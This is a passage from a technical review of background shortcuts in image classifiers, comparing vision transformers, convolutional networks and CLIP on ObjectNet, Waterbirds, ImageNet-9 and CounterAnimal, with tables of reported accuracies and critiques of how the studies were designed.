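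That fall is the combined effect of all the changes. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing the best and worst conditions for a ResNet-152. They report a difference of 15 points between rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. However, they ranked the conditions by accuracy within each class before averaging over classes, which produces a difference even where none exists. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. If the network's true accuracy on a class were 29% in every room (its overall average), chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst. At 5% accuracy, the difference would be about 7 points. Much of the reported effect of the room could therefore be sampling noise. Room is also a coarse measure of background, since the workers decided where in it to put the object and how much clutter to leave in view.

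Clutter can also lower a network's score on ObjectNet, whose photographs often show several objects, while ImageNet photographs mostly show one. If a photograph labelled "chair" also shows a table, the answer "table" counts as wrong, even though the network may have recognised the table without using a shortcut.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the objects in the 18,574 photographs of shared classes. When he ran the same code on the full and cropped photographs, cropping to the box raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The gain over the scores Barbu and colleagues had published was only 10 to 15 points, perhaps because they had processed the images differently. Accuracy on bananas, one of the easiest classes, rose from 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping, using Borji's boxes and larger networks.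 But Borji estimates that even on optimistic assumptions, accuracy would remain at least 15 points below that on ImageNet. He also found wrong labels and objects that people can identify only after careful inspection.

Cropping removes scenery and competing objects and enlarges the target, so even this gain has at least three possible causes. In a smaller experiment, Borji also blacked out the background inside the box. He used ten classes from COCO, a dataset with outlined objects, and trained and tested separate networks on each type of image so that no network was tested on an unfamiliar format. Accuracy was 66.9% on full images, 78.0% on cropped boxes and 80.3% on boxes with the background blacked out. Blacking out the background removes scenery without enlarging the object, but it added only seven correct answers on 300 test images, too few to support a conclusion.

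The effect of removing background also depends on the model. *ImageNet-Hard* reports that zooming in on the centre of the image helped every network trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports a similar split on photographs of oddly rotated objects. A plain grey background lowered accuracy for most models but raised it for the strongest. Rotating the background while the object stayed upright hurt the weaker models but not the strongest. Two models with the same ObjectNet score may therefore fail for different reasons.

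### Drawings, new samples and composed images

A fall in accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is weak evidence that a classifier relies on backgrounds, because texture and colour change so much in these datasets. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) notes that such pictures often lack complex backgrounds. A classifier that relies on water may miss a duck drawn on white paper because the water is gone, but one that relies on feather texture would miss it too, and the two failures lower the score in the same way.

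Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set as closely as they could. They did not deliberately change the backgrounds, so nothing in the design links a drop in accuracy to them. Borji puts the drop at about 11 points for the best models of the time, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate of less than 3.6 points. Small differences in how the images are picked matter, since Recht and colleagues apparently had to choose the images that paid annotators found most obvious to match the difficulty of the original set.

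SI-Score varies an object's size, position and rotation in separate sets of composed images, so it can show, for example, that a network does worse when the object moves away from the centre. The composed images look different from ordinary photographs, so only comparisons within a set isolate the effect of size, position or rotation. Elisha and colleagues report accuracies of 55.7% on the size set, 39.2% on rotation and 33.4% on position for a ViT-B that scored 81.5% on ImageNet. Such a network may have trouble with small or displaced objects even if it does not use the background as evidence for any class.

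### Scores of particular models

The following scores are top-1 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the model's first answer is correct. None of the models were trained on the shifted sets.

| Model | Reported by | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Taesiri and colleagues | 75.8 | – | 0.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 22.9 |
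| ViT-B/32 | Taesiri and colleagues | 75.8 | – | 9.6 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Taesiri and colleagues | 75.0 | – | 71.3 | 66.3 | 87.7 | 58.2 |
| ViT-B | Elisha and colleagues | 81.5 | 71.1 | 16.1 | 35.1 | 33.8 | 35.5 |
| DINOv2 | Elisha and colleagues | 83.2 | 72.8 | 17.5 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 36.8 |

CLIP had no training on ImageNet labels and chose among written class names, while the other models had classifiers for the ImageNet classes. The first three rows are dated, and the last two come from a 2026 paper but describe encoders released by 2023, so the table doesn't show what the strongest encoders of 2025 and 2026 can do. The figures from Elisha and colleagues also need some caution, because the ViT-B they fine-tuned scores 54.3% on ObjectNet in one of their results tables and 42.3% in another.

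### The trend that links ordinary and OOD accuracy

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted test sets too. A new method may therefore raise the ObjectNet score simply by producing a better classifier, with no special effect on robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined this with 204 ImageNet models. They fitted a line to the 78 models trained on ImageNet without any robustness method, after transforming both accuracies with $\text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$:

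$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\text{logit}(x) + b$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and intercept. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above or below this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

Suppose a method raises a model's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 80% and its ObjectNet accuracy from 35% to 40%. If standard models typically reach 35% on ObjectNet when they have 76% on ImageNet, and 39% when they have 80%, only one point of the five-point ObjectNet gain counts as effective robustness.

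The fit was very close for ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00, where 1 means the line explains all the variation) and for ObjectNet (0.95). So standard models rank in mostly the same order on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, and the ObjectNet ranking adds little information about which of them rely on scenery. The pattern differs for ImageNet-A because of how Hendrycks and colleagues selected its images. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 stay near chance. Above that level, a small improvement on ImageNet can accompany a large one on ImageNet-A, so raw gains on ImageNet-A are especially easy to overrate.

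Taori and colleagues partly agree with the objection that users care about accuracy, not distance from a line ($\rho$). They also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a model. They ask for both measures because a method could raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both test sets.

The trend is also only empirical, and some models deviate from it. Most robustness methods in the study gave no benefit on natural shifts, but several models trained on much more data were one or two points above the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows two CLIP models above it on all the ImageNet shifts tested. In the table above, CLIP scores 35 points higher on ObjectNet than a ViT-B/32 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, a gap the trend does not account for.

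Any test of a remedy for shortcuts should at least compare its results with the trend. Steering relevance maps towards the object, for example, has raised ObjectNet scores with little change in ImageNet accuracy. But even a large $\rho$ on ObjectNet could come from better handling of rotation or clutter, so attributing it to less reliance on the background also requires evidence that the background gap has narrowed.

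### When the test images may be in the training data

A model trained on a test image, or a near copy of it, may recognise that image without being robust. Li and colleagues raise this concern, but don't measure the risk, for models trained on billions of Instagram pictures, since the images in ImageNet-A were also photographs that people had put online.

Even without exact copies of test images, a web collection contains cartoons, paintings and drawings of most ImageNet classes, so ImageNet-R may not be out of distribution for a model trained on it. Recognising a new cartoon after seeing many others is a real ability and involves no leak, but the same score then measures generalisation to an unseen style in one model and recognition of a familiar style in another.

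There are two reasons to doubt that overlap explains everything. First, more web data doesn't reliably help. Taori and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Second, CLIP does far better than the ImageNet models on ObjectNet, whose photographs were taken for the benchmark and so could not have been in any earlier web collection. The release dates weaken the second reason, because OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, about a year after ObjectNet came out, so CLIP's training data could have included copies. Barbu and colleagues had foreseen such leaks and put a one-pixel red border around every image so that others could search for copies in training sets. Removing the near copies from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the scores would test the overlap explanation directly.

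Waterbirds has a version of this problem too. Its birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, and according to Barbu and colleagues, researchers had already found that these overlap with ImageNet. Many of the models tested on Waterbirds are pretrained on ImageNet. Some may have been pretrained on a photograph of a test bird in its original surroundings, which could make the bird easier to recognise in front of the wrong background.

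## Are vision transformers more prone to background shortcuts than convolutional networks?

Published comparisons give conflicting answers on whether ViTs are more prone to background shortcuts than convolutional networks. The networks compared usually differ in pretraining images and training recipe as well as architecture, and the differences in pretraining and training often have a larger effect than architecture.

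### Two opposite predictions

Convolutional layers have two built-in assumptions. Each output depends on a small neighbourhood of the image (locality), and the same filters apply everywhere, so when a bird moves, the features it produces move with it (translation equivariance). The network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. A ViT has weaker built-in assumptions. It also applies the same matrices to every patch, but its position vectors let it respond differently to the same patch in different places, and from the first layer, any token can use information from any other.

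This freedom could make ViTs more prone to shortcuts. A network with fewer assumptions can fit more rules to the same images, so it needs more data to rule out the bad ones. Ghosal and colleagues started from this concern, suggesting that the connections between all patches might help a ViT pick up spurious correlations. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain predictions, likewise says that a ViT can attend to arbitrary patches, while a convolutional network integrates information from progressively larger neighbourhoods.

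The same freedom could also make ViTs more robust. Paul and Chen hypothesise that attention helps because it relates distant parts of an image. A ViT could then combine evidence from a bird's beak and its webbed foot as early as the first layer. Consistent with this, Ghosal and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy falls when patches can attend only to their neighbours.

Neither prediction follows from the architecture alone. The late layers of a convolutional network also combine information from most of the picture, and a model with access to the whole picture can use the lake as easily as the bird.

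### The Waterbirds comparison of 2022

Ghosal and colleagues compared three sizes of ViT with three sizes of BiT, a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet. All six models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as the usual ImageNet-1k. They then fine-tuned each model three times by ordinary ERM on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise grey hair, and 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set were men, so the spurious feature was gender.

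| Model | Parameters (millions) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, consistency | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 89.5% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 88.6% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5 | 94.1% | 77.5% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
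| BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% | 87.7% |

The best ViT beat the best BiT by 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with fewer than half as many parameters. The difference was about 10 points between ViT-S/16 and BiT-M-R50x1, which are closer in size. The smallest ViT did worse than every BiT, but it was the only model that had not fitted all the training images.

The consistency column comes from a more direct test. Ghosal and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto both a water and a land background, giving a pair of images $x_i$ and $\bar x_i$ with the same label $y_i$. For a classifier $\hat f$, consistency is the share of correct predictions that survive the change of background:

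$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\hat f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } \hat f(\bar x_i) = y_i\}}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\hat f(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

On this measure, the best ViT led the best BiT by only one point. One reason is that the measure averages over all birds, more than three quarters of which are landbirds, whereas worst-group accuracy covers only the hardest combination of bird and background. The test also probably included birds from the fine-tuning set, which five of the six models had learned to classify perfectly on their original backgrounds, and this may have narrowed the difference. It used 11,788 pairs, exactly the number of images in the training, validation and test sets of Waterbirds combined.

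The two families differed much more on scenes without birds. Ghosal and colleagues gave the networks pictures of land and water from Places and computed a confidence score from the class outputs. They measured how often a bird picture scored higher than an empty scene, where 50% is chance. ViT-B/16 reached 91.0%, and the BiTs reached between 59.0% and 63.4%. ViT-Ti/16 had the lowest worst-group accuracy but still reached 71.6%. A network can thus be better than another at scoring bird pictures above empty scenes and still misclassify more birds on the wrong background.

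### Fewer counterexamples and longer fine-tuning

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the ViTs' advantage to better generalisation from the few training images that break the usual pairing of bird and background. To test this, they removed a growing share of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, down to about five, and fine-tuned ViT-S/16 and BiT-M-R50x1 on the remaining data. Both models lost worst-group accuracy, but the BiT lost it faster and was close to random guessing once 90% of these images were gone. The ViT's drop in accuracy means that it was not simply ignoring the background.

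In the 2024 journal version, Ghosal and colleagues instead shrank the whole training set, keeping the proportions of the four groups roughly the same. They used DeiT-III, a ViT with a newer training recipe.

| Share of training set | Waterbirds on land | DeiT-III-Small | BiT-M-R50x1 | DeiT-III-Base | BiT-M-R50x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 | 76.2% | 75.1% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| 25% | 13 | 63.7% | 63.1% | 71.7% | 62.1% |
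| 10% | 5 | 54.9% | 49.3% | 60.6% | 52.2% |

The larger transformer again performed better when there were few counterexamples. However, the two smaller networks performed almost equally well until only five waterbirds on land were left, so the explanation fits some pairs of networks better than others.

The other experiment fine-tuned a ViT-S/16 for many epochs (passes through the training set). Its average training loss was close to zero after 20 epochs, but the loss on minority examples took 40 epochs to level off. Average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, while accuracy on minority examples rose until about epoch 50. A researcher who stops fine-tuning as soon as average accuracy levels off would therefore overestimate how much the ViT has to depend on the background.

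### How pretraining reverses the order

The 2022 preprint also tested networks pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. Ghosal and colleagues used DeiT transformers, which have the same architecture as ViT but a different pretraining set and stronger alterations of the training images. On Waterbirds, DeiT-B reached a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%, half the 89.3% of ViT-B/16, while the convolutional networks, called BiT-S, reached 60.3% to 64.9%. The ranking on consistency also reversed, with the DeiTs at 71% to 74% and the BiT-S networks at 78% to 81%.

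According to the preprint, transformers are the more robust family only with large-scale pretraining, because without it they tend to memorise training examples. But DeiT's training recipe could also explain the result. In the noise tests by Moayeri and colleagues, DeiT models were likewise less sensitive to the object than the original ViTs.

The journal version makes it possible to check this, because Ghosal and colleagues replaced DeiT with DeiT-III and added the Swin and ConvNeXt families. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The table gives the range of worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds across three sizes of each family, with the DeiT row taken from the preprint.

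| Family | Type | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | – | 71.7–89.3% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 41.8–46.7% | – |
| DeiT-III | Transformer | 65.1–69.8% | 76.2–82.5% |
| Swin | Transformer | 50.7–62.5% | 78.5–87.5% |
| BiT | Convolutional | 60.3–64.9% | 75.1–80.5% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 63.2–67.6% | 69.6–76.7% |

With ImageNet-1k pretraining, DeiT-III beats every BiT-S network, so the reversal reported in the preprint was not a general property of transformers. DeiT-III-Base scores 25 points higher than DeiT-B, although the two have nearly the same architecture and were pretrained on the same dataset. That difference is almost three times the best ViT's lead over the best BiT.

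The amount of pretraining data also matters. Swin-Base and ConvNeXt-B each have about 87 million parameters and the same estimated compute per image. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, Swin-Base leads by 10.8 points (87.5% to 76.7%). After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, it trails by 4.4 points (61.7% to 66.1%), even though its average accuracy is five points higher. A transformer probably doesn't need unrestricted attention to do well on Waterbirds, since Swin-Base comes within two points of ViT-B/16.

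According to the journal abstract, larger transformers and more pretraining data improve robustness. The abstract no longer includes the claim that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. According to the conclusion, both types of network have limited robustness when the pretraining set is small.

On CelebA, the evidence for a reversal is weaker in the journal version than in the preprint. The preprint reports worst-group accuracies of 88.3%, 90.2% and 90.9% for the three convolutional BiT-S networks, and 85.7% to 88.0% for the DeiTs. The journal version reports 88.3%, 84.9% and 83.1% for the same BiT-S networks, and 85.8% to 87.2% for DeiT-III. It does not explain why two of the BiT-S figures changed, and those changes alone turn a clear lead for the convolutional networks into a mixed result.

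In the journal version, Ghosal and colleagues also separated the effect of pretrained features from that of fine-tuning by freezing each network and training only a linear classifier on its features. ViT-B/16 and BiT-M-R50x3 tied at 68.3% worst-group accuracy, but the smaller transformers did far worse than the smaller BiTs, with 35.9% for ViT-S/16 and 62.1% for BiT-M-R50x1. The ViT-S/16 classifier failed to fit the counterexamples even in training, where its worst-group accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 98.0% for the BiT classifier. The ViTs' lead on Waterbirds therefore appeared only when fine-tuning could change the features.

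Without pretraining, every ViT and BiT fitted the Waterbirds training set perfectly but scored at most 0.1% on the worst test group.

### Pasted objects in ImageNet-9

Paul and Chen compared a ViT with a BiT, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and added a ResNet-50 as a baseline. They concluded that the ViT was more robust to background changes than the BiT, but their ImageNet-9 results support this on one measure and contradict it on another.

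| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 96.7% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 6.8 | 20.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 94.3% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 4.6 | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 | 22.3% |

The ViT classifies the most images correctly when the background is random (Mixed-Rand), but the BiT has the smallest background gap. The BiT's accuracy drops 13.1 points from the original images to Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the object, compared with 8.2 for the ViT. Much of the BiT's weakness on Mixed-Rand therefore seems to come from the cutting and pasting, which leaves it with fewer correct answers to lose when the background changes.

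The ranking changes again on the challenge score, which Paul and Chen describe as measuring how well a model detects objects that are vulnerable to a change of background. The ResNet-50 comes first, despite being much smaller and pretrained on less data. Paul and Chen found this surprising and suggested that cutting the image into patches may limit the ViT's ability to process local structure. They took some of their ResNet-50 results from earlier reports, so small differences from that baseline may also reflect how others ran the test.

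### A white square planted in each class

It is hard to know how easily each network can detect a spurious feature in natural backgrounds. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) instead added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, at a location that depended on the class. They used small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), where the square covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, as well as handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). They then trained a ViT, a convolutional network and a fully connected network, and compared their accuracy on test images with and without the square.

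All three architectures were nearly perfect with the square and much worse without it. The ViT lost the most accuracy on every dataset, and the convolutional network lost the least. The paper plots these losses but doesn't give the numbers. Higher learning rates and longer training increased reliance on the square in all three architectures.

Longer training had the opposite effect on the ViT that Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds, and the difference may come from the training sets. Waterbirds includes 240 training images that contradict the background rule, and a network can keep learning from them after it has fitted the rest. The white-square training set has no such images, so more training gives the network no examples that would correct the shortcut.

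The experiment is also less neutral between architectures than it looks, because the location of the square reveals the class. A ViT receives location directly through its position vectors, whereas a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and may discard much of the location information before classifying. Geirhos and colleagues made the same point about their stars and moons. The result is good evidence that small ViTs pick up location cues easily, but a lake behind a duck is a different kind of cue. It can appear anywhere, and it consists of colours and textures that convolutional filters detect well.

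In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a shortcut based on intensity. They report that convolutional networks trained at low learning rates were less likely to rely entirely on the shortcut, while ViTs, particularly those without positional encodings, made almost no use of the real image content. A ViT without positional encodings has little information about where a square is, so these networks more plausibly relied on the intensity cue than on position.

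### Varying how reliable the cue is

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, changed the reliability of the cue and asked whether different networks react in the same way. They overlaid each CIFAR-10 image with one of ten textures. With probability $p$ the texture was the one assigned to the image's own class, and otherwise it belonged to another class. For $K$ classes, the texture $T$ then carries

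$$\log_2 K - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the label $Y$, where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the texture matches the class. The total is zero when textures are random ($p$ = 0.10 for ten classes) and 3.32 bits when they always match.

Park and colleagues froze six pretrained networks: two ResNets, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16, DINOv2 (a ViT pretrained without labels) and OpenCLIP (a ViT pretrained on images and captions). They trained a simple classifier on each network's features, and another on raw pixels. The test images showed an object of one class under the texture of another. The table gives averages over all seven classifiers.

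| $p$ in training | Information in the texture | Answers naming the object | Answers naming the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 bits | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 bits | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 bits | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 bits | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell by 12 points as $p$ rose from 0.10 to 0.75, and by more than 33 points when the last counterexamples were removed. In a similar test on textured digits, which included Swin, the total drop was larger, from 58.9% to 0.5%.

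The same network can name the object in most conflicting images or in very few, depending on its training images. With $p$ = 0.50, a classifier on ViT-B/16 features named the object in 72.5% of the conflicting images, compared with 3.7% when it was trained on degraded images whose textures always matched. Its accuracy on images with the usual pairing was 89% in both cases.

Park and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, and neither architecture consistently did better. On textured digits, after early training with a texture that perfectly predicted the digit, an attention network named the digit in 48.0% of images where the two conflicted, compared with 3.2% for a convolutional network. On artificial shapes, both types stayed below 6% after ordinary training with a highly predictive texture. In a separate experiment, two convolutional networks trained with random textures lost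 most of the benefit after one epoch with a strong texture cue, falling from 30.5% to 4.7%.

Park and colleagues warn against using their results to rank architectures, partly because raw pixels and untrained networks can do well on the simpler tasks. The artificial texture also covers the whole image, unlike scenery behind an object. Because the features are frozen, the experiment measures which features a new classifier uses, not how the original network learned them. The results show that a classifier trained on features from either a transformer or a convolutional network can rely on a shortcut when the training data contain no counterexamples.

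### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Ghosal and colleagues matched the pretraining datasets but not the fine-tuning. They used an initial learning rate of 0.03 for the transformers and 0.003 for the BiTs. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for 2,000 steps, the smaller ViTs for 1,000 and the BiTs for 500, or about 214, 107 and 53 passes through the training set at 512 images per step. The BiTs fit every training image, so they were not undertrained in the usual sense, but we can't tell from this experiment how they would have done with the ViTs' longer schedule. The ViT and BiT that Paul and Chen tested also differed in optimiser and regularisation (the ViT used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training).

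A further experiment in the journal version of the Ghosal study shows that giving every network the same training recipe doesn't solve the problem. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned two networks of similar size, altering the training images in different ways. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions.

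| Alteration | DeiT-III-Small, worst group | BiT-M-R50x1, worst group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.2% | 75.1% | 1.1 |
| Mixup | 79.6% | 62.8% | 16.8 |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 40.8% | 36.8 |
| RandAugment | 81.2% | 78.7% | 2.5 |

In each row, both networks receive the same alteration, yet the transformer's lead ranges from 1 to 37 points. CutMix may hurt because a pasted rectangle of lake carries part of the "waterbird" label even when it contains no bird, but that doesn't explain why the transformer was unharmed. Stronger alterations don't reliably help either. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) found that heavy augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with controlled backgrounds.

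A fair comparison would use the same pretraining images, labels and method for both architectures, and match the networks in parameters and compute. For fine-tuning, it would give each architecture the same budget to tune its learning rate, schedule and augmentation, and choose the settings by the same validation measure. The study would also need to state that measure, because tuning for average accuracy can select a different network from tuning for worst-group accuracy.

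Holding the pretraining data fixed is the easiest of these conditions to meet. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) included only models trained on ImageNet-1k, though it studied a different problem, recognising objects from fragments. The convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and the ViTs 31.2%, not a significant difference.

Researchers should test the networks with birds that were not used in any earlier training, pasted onto both kinds of background, and report the accuracy on each background as well as the change. The comparison also needs several independently pretrained networks of each type. Ghosal and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning three times but started from downloaded pretrained models, so their error bars don't include any variation from pretraining.

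## Does pretraining on web-scale data remove the problem?

The largest pretraining sets come from the web and pair each image with a caption instead of a class label. CLIP models, the best known of those trained this way, still lose accuracy when the background changes, though researchers disagree about how much of their loss on the main benchmark comes from the background itself. Researchers had hoped web-scale pretraining would cure shortcuts, partly because CLIP did far better on ObjectNet than an ImageNet-trained ViT with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images.

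Near copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's lead on the older test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports on CLIP models retrained on LAION, a public web collection, without the images closest to each test set. The pruned collection was about as similar to the test set as ImageNet's training images are. A ViT-B/32's accuracy fell most on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, by a relative 11% and 6%, though the training data could still have included many other drawings.

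### How CLIP matches images to captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder, often a ViT, and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of the same length. In training, the model receives a batch of $N$ images with their captions and learns to tell which caption belongs to which image. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, describe the loss. With $x_i$ as the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ as the vector of its caption, it is

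$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i^\top y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i^\top y_j/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i^\top y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j^\top y_i/\tau)}$$

The first term is small if each image is most similar to its own caption, and the second is small if each caption is most similar to its own image. The number $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones.

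A CLIP model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a duck", and the model picks the class whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

The loss rewards matching an image to its caption even when the match depends on the background rather than the object. Suppose a batch contains one duck on a lake among thousands of pictures of shoes, meals and buildings. The lake alone is nearly enough to find the caption "a duck", so the training step also pulls the image features of lakes towards the word "duck". Captions that leave out the scenery therefore strengthen background cues, while captions that mention it could weaken them. For example, "a duck on a lawn" names the lawn separately from the duck, and if the batch also contains a duck on a lake, the encoder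 has to represent the animal and the scenery separately to match both captions.

Ranasinghe and colleagues argue that CLIP easily confuses background with foreground because it learns little about where things are. When they used its patch vectors to label each region of a photograph, the average overlap with the correct regions was 16%. They raised this to 51% in their own version by starting from DINO's weights and replacing the class token with the maximum over all patches. They also report better robustness to spurious correlations. The localisation results are only indirect evidence of shortcut learning, because a model can locate a bird badly and still classify it by its beak.

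### A proof that captions need not help

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove for a simplified CLIP that matching images to captions can teach a background shortcut. In their model, the label $y$ and the background $a$ are each +1 or −1, and they agree with probability $p$. The image has an object feature with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$, and a background feature with mean $\mu a$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Both encoders are linear. If $p$ is close to 1 and the background signal is strong enough, the zero-shot error on images with the wrong background is at least $1 - \Phi(\kappa)$, apart from terms that vanish as the data grow, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

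$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_o^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

For example, take $\sigma_o = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ practically equal to 1. Then $\kappa = -1/2.5 = -0.4$, and the model misclassifies at least 66% of the images with the wrong background. Their matching result for images with the usual background gives at least 98% accuracy.

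The proof shows that the training method offers no guarantee, but it assumes that the background signal is stronger than the object signal and almost never contradicts it. This may not be true of web photographs for most objects.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object. Most pictures showed the object on a background colour typical of its class. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour. With either type of caption, CLIP was not clearly more robust to new pairings of object and colour than a network fine-tuned on class labels. However, a small dataset with one dominant colour per class gives a model far fewer counterexamples than the web does.

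### CounterAnimal

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 zero-shot. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on Waterbirds and an accuracy of 91.9% on ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand images. The model was not trained on Waterbirds, where 95% of training birds appear on matching backgrounds, so any shortcuts it used came from its web data. Wang and colleagues argue that tests like these overstate CLIP's robustness because they were designed around the shortcuts that ImageNet models learn. Wang's team built CounterAnimal to find the shortcuts that CLIP models learn from web data.

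They collected recent photographs of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, with 300 to 800 photographs per animal. They removed poor photographs by hand, including those in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small in the picture, and labelled the background of the rest as one of 14 types, such as snow, water or grass. Then they tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pairs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points across backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy formed the "common" (or "easy") group, and those with the background that gave the lowest formed the "counter" (or "hard") group. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photographs.

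For polar bears, the selecting model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8% in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The table shows results for selected models, all choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The last column compares the odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers per wrong one) in the two groups. For example, a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B gives 2.73 correct answers per wrong one on common photographs and 1.14 on counter photographs, so its odds fall by a factor of 2.4.

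| Model | Training data | Common | Counter | Drop (points) | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 3.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 2.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.4 |
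| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
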